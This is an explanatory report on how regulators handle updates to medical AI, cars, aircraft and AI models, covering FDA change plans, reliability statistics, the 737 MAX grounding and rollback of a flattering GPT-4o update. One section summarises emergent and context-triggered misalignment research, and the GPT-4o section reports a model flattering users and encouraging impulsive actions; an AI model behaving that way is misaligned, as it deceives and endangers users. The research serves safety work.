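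The second part is a protocol that sets out, for each change, how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure the result and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and drop the update, unless it can trace the problem to something unrelated to the plan.

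In the third part, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change and then of all the changes together. The FDA also suggests a table linking each change to its tests. Reviewers of the 787's batteries had no such document.

An authorised plan is legally part of the device, so a manufacturer generally has to apply again to change the plan. If it departs from the plan without applying, the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

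### One update inside the plan and one outside

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and to make the device work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA's example uses letters for the accuracy figures, so the numbers here are invented. The original software detects 86% of misplaced tubes. Under the plan, the manufacturer may release a retrained version only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its detection rate lies above 86%. The new version finds 364 of the 400 misplaced tubes in the test set:

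364 ÷ 400 = 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 94%

The manufacturer can release this version. If it had tested only 100 such X-rays and found 91 of the tubes, the same detection rate would not have been enough, because the interval would have started at about 85%.

The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and finds that it is just as accurate. This update falls outside the plan and needs a new application. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because an error rate that is acceptable for feeding tubes may be too high for collapsed lungs.

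An update can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tested it. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to measure the results against a different reference standard from the one it had specified. The FDA would require a new application. This is strict but sensible, because a company that can choose the reference standard after training can choose one that makes a weak model look good.

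The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a plan allowed a loss of two percentage points in some measure, and the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could add up to a loss of ten points. Comparing each version with the original as well limits the total loss to two points. Aviation regulators have argued for years about whether to use a fixed reference like this.

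Pass marks give less protection if a manufacturer can keep trying. A retrained model that is no better than the original has about a 2.5% chance of passing the feeding-tube test by luck. If the manufacturer trains ten such models and tests each on fresh data:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure. Recording the failures at least lets an inspector see how many there were.

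Manufacturers have used pre-approved change plans for real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also had to keep each patient's data in a single data set and check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for any subgroup.

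Most AI medical devices still have no plan for changes approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. An undated notice in Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* puts the total number of devices with plans at around 107. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, so probably fewer than one in ten had a plan. The share may grow, because many of those devices predate the guidance on plans. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

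### Approving a change or approving a process

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption in Article 43(4) for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. CERRE points out that the system must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

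*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. This matters more in the EU than it would in the US, because the provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can write the plan, judge it adequate and rely on it. In the US, the FDA can authorise a device but require the manufacturer to withdraw a poor plan.

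The EU also regulates medical devices under separate legislation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that under the current rules, an update may require a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell devices whose models never change. The proposed reform would introduce plans like the FDA's.

UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, requires a carmaker to have a system for managing software updates. An approval authority examines that system and certifies it for up to three years. The carmaker must be able to identify the software in its vehicles and work out whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. It must also check whether the update adds or enables functions that were absent when the authority approved the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority. Otherwise it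 can release the update.

The certificate records only the authority's judgement that the carmaker can tell which updates need approval, whereas an FDA plan approves particular updates, provided they pass their tests.

Approving a process works better for unexpected changes, because the carmaker has a procedure even for an update nobody foresaw. But it relies on the company to classify its own updates correctly, and if the company wrongly decides that one is harmless, the authority may not hear of it. Boeing and the FAA followed an established process for the 737 MAX, yet the details of MCAS did not reach the specialists who would have questioned them. For predictable changes, approving the change itself is safer, because an outsider has already examined the standard it must meet.

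The two approaches can also support each other. The FDA must refuse a plan for a device that needs its most demanding type of approval if the manufacturer's production and quality controls break the agency's rules. The large AI developers' safety frameworks are also processes, but no authority certifies them. Certification could establish whether developers test models before release and who can stop a release, but it would not show that any particular model is safe.

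### When a permitted update changes other systems

CERRE's hospital example, in which one vendor's new risk ratings disturb another vendor's alarms, is a good test of advance approval, because the update follows its plan exactly. The full example links four systems:

- System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests anaesthetic doses, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
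- System C watches patients on the ward, with tighter alarm limits for the high-risk ones.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates of who is likely to get worse.

The planned update makes system A more accurate for elderly people and is probably not a substantial modification of any of the four systems. But the ratings that B and C now receive mean something different from the ones their vendors used for testing.

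In the earlier version of this example, 80 of every 1,000 patients lost their high-risk rating. If 5% of those patients get worse after surgery, and system C notices 90% of such cases in time with tight limits but only 70% with loose ones, then:

80 × 5% = 4 patients who get worse

4 × (90% − 70%) = 0.8 fewer timely warnings per 1,000 patients

Looser limits also cause fewer false alarms, which may help nurses respond faster to the real ones. The update could therefore make the ward safer or more dangerous. Meanwhile, system B may be less cautious with the same 80 patients, and system D may free their beds sooner.

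The FDA's impact assessment would catch only part of this, because it covers effects on other functions of the same device but not on another company's product. The manufacturer must also tell users about changes in performance. A doctor who reads such a notice can interpret the new ratings differently, but the alarm software will keep applying its old limits.

System A's plan could include a limit on its outputs, for example that the share of patients rated high-risk must stay between 18% and 22%. If an update moved the share outside that range, the vendor would have to warn its customers before releasing it. This limit is easy to check, but the share could stay at 20% even if different patients were rated high-risk. The hospital would learn more by running the old and new versions on the same past patients and comparing what B, C and D do with each set of ratings. The hospital is probably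 the right party to run this test, with the vendors' help, because only it knows how the four systems connect.

### Changes that nobody can describe beforehand

The main limit of these plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee such changes. In an FDA example, a company retrains intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The retrained model is no better at detecting instability, but the company notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The company has to apply again to advertise this new ability.

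This limit is useful for a narrow device because it sends surprising changes to a reviewer. It would be much harder to work with for a general-purpose model, because replacing the model can alter thousands of behaviours at once, and "a newer and better model" is not a specific change. The FDA's example also involves a company that notices the new ability and wants to sell it, whereas chatbot users can discover an ability that the developer never advertised and start relying on it.

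The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI. In August, it announced a discussion paper on the subject (FDA, 2026), which is neither guidance nor policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper would base oversight on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm Katten says manufacturers may have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it is built on. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public, some of them about AI agents. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

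A usable plan for a general-purpose model would probably have to set limits on the system and leave the developer free to change whatever it likes within them. For the hospital's note-summarising assistant, it might look like this:

| Subject | The update is inside the plan if | The hospital decides again if |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant only reads notes and drafts text | It gains a tool that acts, such as ordering scans |
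| Permissions | It sees the same records, and a doctor approves each summary | It can open other records or file a summary by itself |
| Errors | It omits allergies in fewer than 1 in 200 summaries | It misses that limit, or gets worse for any group of patients |
| Computation | It uses no more per summary than in the tests | The supplier raises the maximum |
| Other abilities | It stays below set scores on tests of, for example, unrequested diagnosis | It exceeds a score |
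| Duration | The plan is less than a year old | The year is over |

The limits on tools and permissions are the most dependable. The hospital can enforce them with its own software, whatever the new model can do, and can check them without understanding the model. They also address the assistant's most dangerous change, which came from new tools rather than a better model. They do less to prevent harm from the assistant's text, such as a confident but wrong diagnosis that a tired doctor accepts.

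The pass marks in the FDA's examples are mostly minimums, such as detecting at least a certain share of misplaced tubes. A general-purpose model also needs upper limits on its abilities, which are harder to apply because it is difficult to show that a model stays below them. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

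A maximum set just above today's models would also require the hospital to review most major releases. That is reasonable because those updates are the most likely to bring abilities nobody planned for, but a developer's top models can arrive less than three months apart. A hospital that cannot review new models that often could use its contract to require the supplier to keep the old model running until the hospital decides on the new one.

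## Carrying old safety evidence across an update

A hospital that wants to switch to a new AI model has to decide how many of its old tests to repeat. Repeating them all for every update would be safest, but slow and expensive. Engineers usually trace what a change affects and test those parts again. They then run regression tests to look for accidental damage elsewhere, and argue that the old evidence still holds for the rest. This method depends on knowing how far the effects of a change reach, which is much easier for an aircraft than for a neural network.

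### Finding where a change stops

In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee proposed a step-by-step method for finding the affected area, meaning the parts and characteristics of a changed aircraft that need a new demonstration of compliance. The FAA has not adopted it. Engineers would sort every component, function and characteristic into one of four groups:

- **Directly affected:** the manufacturer changed it on purpose.
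- **Indirectly affected:** the manufacturer left it alone, but the loads, temperatures or other conditions it works under have changed.
- **Undetermined:** nobody knows yet whether its conditions have changed.
- **Unaffected:** its conditions are the same as before, so the old evidence still holds.

Suppose a manufacturer gives an airliner a new wing. The change directly affects the wing and indirectly affects the part of the fuselage that holds it, because the loads there have changed. The effect further along the fuselage is uncertain, so engineers might attach strain gauges and take measurements in flight. If the readings near the tail match those from the old aircraft, the tail is unaffected. If they differ, the engineers extend the area they treat as affected and keep measuring further out until they find structure that hasn't changed.

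The final certification plan may not leave any item undetermined. If the engineers don't investigate an item, or the investigation is inconclusive, the item counts as affected. This is a good default because it stops an applicant from saving money by skipping the investigation. It also covers cases where proving that something is unaffected would take as much work as testing it again. In the committee's example of a helicopter given a fourth rotor blade and a higher maximum weight, checking whether the pilots' workload has changed would probably require the same evaluation as showing compliance, so workload goes into the affected area.

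Changing one part of the helicopter can also require changes to another. The manufacturer keeps the same autopilot computers, but the aircraft responds differently with four blades, so engineers have to adjust the autopilot's software and take the new version through the full software checks.

The committee is less consistent about old test data. Under its proposed policy, an area counts as affected if its conditions have changed, even if the old tests had enough margin to cover the new conditions. The manufacturer may use the old data to show compliance, but has to justify doing so. In the helicopter example, however, the gearbox's endurance counts as unaffected if the old test conditions cover the extra weight. The stricter rule seems better, because it requires someone to explain in writing why the old test is good enough.

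For rules that concern the whole aircraft, the committee would extend the affected area further. If a manufacturer replaces a cockpit display, the area would include every system that contributes to the same possible failure, but not the landing gear if it plays no part. On the 737 MAX, this test would probably have included the angle-of-attack sensors that MCAS relied on.

### What 3,000 clean trials are worth

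Regression tests matter most when tracing is unreliable, as on the F-35, where new software often broke functions that had worked before. But they can find only failures common enough to turn up in the sample.

Suppose the hospital has now checked 3,000 of its AI assistant's summaries without finding a missed allergy. If the checks are independent, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

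(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The supplier then replaces the model. The hospital checks 300 summaries from the new one and again finds nothing wrong:

new trials only: 3 ÷ 300 = 1 in 100

old and new trials together: 3 ÷ 3,300 = 1 in 1,100

The bound differs by a factor of eleven, although nobody has ever seen the assistant miss an allergy. The hospital requires fewer than 1 missed allergy in 200 summaries. 300 trials without a miss are not enough to show that on their own, and the hospital would need about 600.

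A limit of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for a safety system. The requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was 1 failure in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

A clean run of 300 is also weak evidence that nothing has got worse. If the old model missed 1 allergy in 1,000 summaries and the new one misses 3, the hospital still has a good chance of seeing no failures:

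0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that this assumption can be very optimistic as clean results accumulate. In an extreme case, if the 3,000 summaries came from 300 patients with ten nearly identical notes each, they would provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials.

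Aviation partly makes up for the shortage of trials by building evidence in stages. Test pilots might make about 1,000 flights before certification, while a successful airliner family makes tens of millions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains why certification can still be reasonable. The test flights only have to justify the first six months of service with a small fleet, and those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger one. If a developer replaces an AI model every three months, users never get past the first stage unless evidence carries over between versions.

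### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Under standard statistical methods, any change to a system or its use invalidates the earlier evidence, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. To keep relying on that evidence, an assessor needs a similarity argument showing that the new version fails no more often than the old one when used for the same job in the same conditions.

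Regulators already accept claims of this kind. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the examples of US medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law, which requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent". They then work out what such a claim is worth. If the old failure rate p is known exactly, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, then before any new tests:

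worst-case expected failure rate = 1 − c × (1 − p)

with p = 1 in 1,000 and c = 95%: 1 − 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 5.1%

with p = 1 in 1,000 and c = 99.9%: 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.2%

With 95% confidence that the updated system is no worse, the worst-case failure rate is about 50 times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt, because the formula assumes that a worse system would fail every time. A few trials without a failure would rule that out, but doubt about the update can still easily outweigh a long record from the old version. Collecting more old data does not remove that doubt.

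The strength of the safety claim also depends on the kind of update. Suppose the hospital keeps its model and adds a separate program that checks each summary against the patient's allergy list and blocks any summary that omits an allergy. The new system can then miss an allergy only where the old one would have missed it, so it is no worse, however good the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement". The claim is weaker if the hospital instead replaces the model with one that the supplier trained by better methods. Those methods may produce better models on average, but the new model could still fail on notes that the old one handled correctly.

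If the assessor can support only the weaker claim, further failure-free trials of the old system can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. This counterintuitive result arises because the calculation must allow for the worst case consistent with what the assessor knows, and in that case the new system falls short exactly when the old one is excellent.

Unconditional improvement avoids the problem. Suppose the old system has such a long clean record that its failure rate is almost certainly no higher than 1 in 10,000. After n clean trials of the new system, the lowest justified confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 is:

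confidence = c × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (c × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Clean new trials needed for 95% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |
| 95% | none |

Testing without earlier evidence takes about 3,000 trials. A 90% similarity argument cuts that number by more than two thirds, while a 50% argument does not reduce it. The comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently.

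The last row is the most worrying, because an assessor who simply declares 95% confidence needs no new tests. The assessor's confidence should be based on how often past changes that seemed safer turned out to do harm. If none of a supplier's last 20 updates made things worse, the true share of harmful updates could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That record supports a figure of about 86%, which would still leave the hospital needing roughly 1,250 new trials. Few AI suppliers could offer even 20 comparable updates.

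*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit for autonomous vehicles that move to an environment with fewer difficult situations. With 200 clean trials in the new environment, confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old environment raises it to about 90%, but more old trials beyond that add almost nothing.

An assessor who is certain that an update is an improvement still cannot start with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that doing so gives optimistic results. Suppose a system is equally likely to be perfect or to have a fault that makes it fail once in 10 trials. A hundred trials without a failure would almost rule out the fault. Now suppose an update reduces the faulty version's failure rate to 1 in 100. The system is never worse than before, but tests are more likely to miss the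 rarer failures, so 100 trials without a failure still leave a 27% chance that it is faulty.

### Looking for an unaffected area in a neural network

A new model may not affect limits that the hospital enforces with its own software. The model itself is harder to divide into separate parts, because it uses many of the same weights to answer very different questions.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Models they trained on secure code did not show this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports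 that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the results were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how widely the behaviour had changed.

Other training data can have larger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% when models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data answered questions outside their training subject.

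The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. They also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment appeared late, after a model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the new skill, and a test found no significant difference in misalignment from a model trained on secure code. This is encouraging for developers, but the test could have missed rare failures.

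Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the training subject. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% has therefore shifted by 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models, with no clear relation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein had found larger models more susceptible. The results may differ because the studies used different training data and tests.

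Two results from Domingues and colleagues suggest that an update's effects can be limited. Training on the same prompts with good answers caused almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning does not always do broad damage. The model that barely shifted has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of the processing in 48 of its 64 layers untouched, which the researchers offer as a possible explanation. If they are right, engineers might be able to limit an update's reach by choosing which parts of a model to train.

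Their results also show how a regression test can miss a change. Many researchers still use the eight questions from the original experiment and report one overall score. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on one set of misaligned mathematics data left the average score at zero but shifted deception by 0.31. A hospital should therefore check each behaviour separately, even if the overall score has not changed.

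Harmful behaviour can also appear only in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data that included a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data.

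A good regression test would therefore include prompts that resemble the data the developer used to train the update. The hospital can write these prompts only if its supplier describes that data, which is reasonable to ask for in a contract.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The activity shifted in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated ones. From the activity before fine-tuning, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores across questions. These predictions could help testers choose what to test first, but they leave at least half of the variation unexplained, which is too much to declare any subject unaffected.

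Good behaviour can also spread. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the conversations made up only a tenth of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions less than 0.4% of the time, compared with about 20% in the first experiment. But when instructed to put its answer into a Python coding template, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time.

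The researchers think adding good examples may still be worthwhile, because it also makes misbehaviour rarer when a prompt does resemble the harmful data. But an assessor cannot yet predict how broadly a given round of training will affect behaviour, for better or worse.

Under the aviation committee's default, all of a retrained model would count as affected, because retesting is the only dependable way to show that a behaviour has not changed. This is a good reason to put important protections in separate software, where the old evidence can remain valid when the model changes.

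### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case should last as long as the system, from the start of development until people stop using it, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains. For AI, Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 a management system for "dynamic" safety cases, in which software can check parts of the argument against current measurements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* builds on this with a reusable argument for updates. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and four kinds of evidence support it:

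- The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change.
- Tests found no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version.
- Safety indicators stayed within limits that the developer had set beforehand.
- Records show that somebody checked and approved the revised safety case.

The test for deterioration is too weak as written, because a small sample makes it easier to pass. Suppose the old model missed no allergies in 300 summaries and the new one misses four. If the models are equally good, the probability of a result like this is about 6% on a standard one-sided test, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Yet four misses in 300 is more than twice the hospital's limit. A safer test would require the supplier to show that any deterioration is no greater than a maximum set in advance.

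For the hospital's assistant, the links between claims and measurements might look like this, with invented limits:

| Claim | Measurement | What reopens the argument |
|---|---|---|
| It misses allergies in fewer than 1 in 200 summaries | Checked summaries from the current model | A new model without 600 clean checks |
| It can only produce text | The list of its permissions | Any new permission |
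| Doctors compare summaries with the notes | How often they open the notes | A rate below 90% |
| The update made nothing important worse | Both versions' results on the same notes | A loss larger than the agreed margin |

The table shows the hospital which claims a change undermines. If the system gets a new permission, the hospital has to recheck the second claim, but the allergy tests remain valid. A new model means rechecking the first and last claims.

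A developer may need to revise a safety case because of developments outside the product, even if its model hasn't changed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions the discovery of clever jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and changes that make other steps of an attack easier.

A safety case updated every month can be more misleading than one everyone knows is old, because readers who see recent dates and indicators within their limits may assume that someone has reconsidered the whole argument. But the measurement in the table would not show whether a doctor read the notes or only opened them. An assumption that nobody wrote down, like the one about overheating in the 787's battery cells, has no indicator.

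A fixed document has the same blind spots, though, and people have fewer occasions to notice them. The hospital can also give each written assumption an owner and an expiry date, and treat any claim that relies on it as unsupported once the date passes, much as the aviation committee treats undetermined areas as affected. To find the unwritten assumptions, somebody outside the team should occasionally watch how people use the system and list its assumptions without starting from the existing document. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended judging every change against the whole aircraft system, including the pilots and the maintenance crew.

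## Monitoring in service and withdrawing an update

Any approval process will sometimes approve a dangerous system. Somebody then has to notice the danger in service, estimate its size, and restrict or withdraw the system while engineers repair it. The repaired version needs its own approval. Aviation regulators have long done this through airworthiness directives, and the 737 MAX is a well-documented case in which they acted too late.

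### How an airworthiness directive works

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to everyone who operates a particular type of aircraft, engine or part. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists, or will develop, in other products of the same design. The directive may require an inspection, a new part, a software update or a change to the flight manual. Normally the FAA publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but in an emergency it sends the order straight to operators.

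As the FAA (2020) explains in its preliminary review of the 737 MAX, its staff search safety data for hazards, assess the risk and look for causes. They can skip steps when a case is urgent. Each country is responsible for the aircraft on its own register, so when the FAA issues an order, it also notifies foreign regulators, who decide whether to impose the same one.

### Nine days after the first crash

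Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators shared their first analysis of the flight data with the FAA on 4 November. An angle-of-attack sensor had sent false readings, and the stabiliser had moved as it would if MCAS had activated repeatedly. The FAA assessed the risk the next day and issued an emergency directive on 7 November.

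The directive told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to switch off the motor that moves it. The FAA had some reason to expect this to work, because the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had met the same failure, switched off the motor and landed safely. The agency concluded that an average crew could cope without any warning, although only two crews were known to have faced the failure and one of them had crashed.

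The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The agency thought a name missing from the pilots' manuals could confuse them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure looked significantly different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that this slowed their diagnosis. Most 737 MAX pilots first learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

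### An estimate of 15 more crashes

In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never repaired MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. The agency expected a repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to stop, but the fleet was still small and the repair was supposed to be months away. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate implies:

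15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash in 9,600 aircraft-years

An average of 375 aircraft flying for the eight months until July would accumulate about 250 aircraft-years, with about a 2.6% chance of another crash. Some people would accept that risk to avoid grounding an airliner, though it is high for a danger regulators already know about.

The aircraft's actual record was much worse. The fleet had grown from nothing to about 240 aircraft in 17 months. If it grew steadily, it had flown roughly 170 aircraft-years and had one crash:

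at the FAA's estimated rate: 250 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.026 crashes expected by July

at the rate so far: 250 ÷ 170 ≈ 1.5 crashes expected by July

The second figure corresponds to a 77% chance of at least one crash. The figure is very uncertain, because a single crash in 170 aircraft-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates from one crash in 30 aircraft-years to one in 6,700. But even the lowest of those rates is higher than the FAA's estimate, so the decision to keep flying depended on the directive greatly reducing the crash rate.

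The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false MCAS activation. If one in ten would fail, the estimated chance of a crash by July rises from 2.6% to about 23%. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA.

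The agency could have tested its assumption by putting 20 airline crews through the failure in a simulator. If 1 crew in 100 mishandled it on average, the probability of three or more of the 20 doing so would be about 1 in 1,000. That result would have justified grounding the fleet before Christmas. Twenty successes would have been less informative, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

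The FAA also had a reason to suspend operations that did not depend on predicting crashes. On 17 December, Boeing told the FAA that it had analysed MCAS failures before MCAS was redesigned during flight testing, and had not repeated the analysis. The version in service therefore lacked part of the evidence needed for approval. The FAA could have suspended operations until Boeing supplied that evidence. Instead, both organisations asked whether Boeing had broken any rules and concluded that it had not.

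A regulator cannot sensibly ground every aircraft type after its first crash, since many crashes have nothing to do with the design. But in this case, within a week, the flight data pointed to an automatic function. The FAA could have done more than issue a checklist without grounding the aircraft, such as requiring simulator training or stopping deliveries. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

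### Three days after the second crash

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had disagreed and recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the two accidents looked similar. MarketBeat (2023) reported that one preliminary analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. According to AVweb, FAA officials told the inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data.

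On 13 March, satellite tracking data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been in the position that allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

If the 25% estimate was right, waiting three days carried this risk:

1 − 0.75^(3/60) ≈ 1.4%

That is high for a delay whose main benefit was greater certainty about the cause. The FAA could have lifted a grounding within days if the data had pointed to a different cause. Waiting for data makes more sense when stopping is hard to reverse or endangers people in some other way. The inspector general found that the decision followed the FAA's usual processes but called those processes outdated, according to KTVZ (2023).

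### What Boeing had to show before flights resumed

In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the repair might take about six weeks. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, almost two years later. By then the work covered much more than the fault behind the crashes.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
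| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates once for each high-angle event |
| Repeated activations could overpower the pilots | A limit on its commands leaves the pilots enough control |
| Safety after some rare computer failures depended on a quick response by the pilots | The flight computers check each other and stop false commands |

Boeing and the FAA found the rare computer failure only when they reviewed the wider system around MCAS. The repaired software worked in simulators, but in January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with it.

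The FAA did not delegate any of the compliance decisions on the MCAS changes to Boeing employees this time. By August 2020 its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, and experts not involved in the original approval had checked the work. Crews from several airlines had flown a simulator with the new software. Before flights could resume, operators had to install the changes, test both sensors on every aircraft and train their pilots. A narrower review might have returned the aircraft to service much sooner but left the computer failure uncorrected.

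### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

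Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also ran safety tests, mostly about malicious users, and then gave the model to a small group of users and measured their ratings, preferences and usage. The results generally looked good, but no test measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

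The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used similar ratings to judge whether it was good. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly both in training and in the trial. The expert testers provided a more independent check, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

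By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other measurements look good, and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides by itself whether a concern is serious enough to block a release.

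### Grok's new instructions

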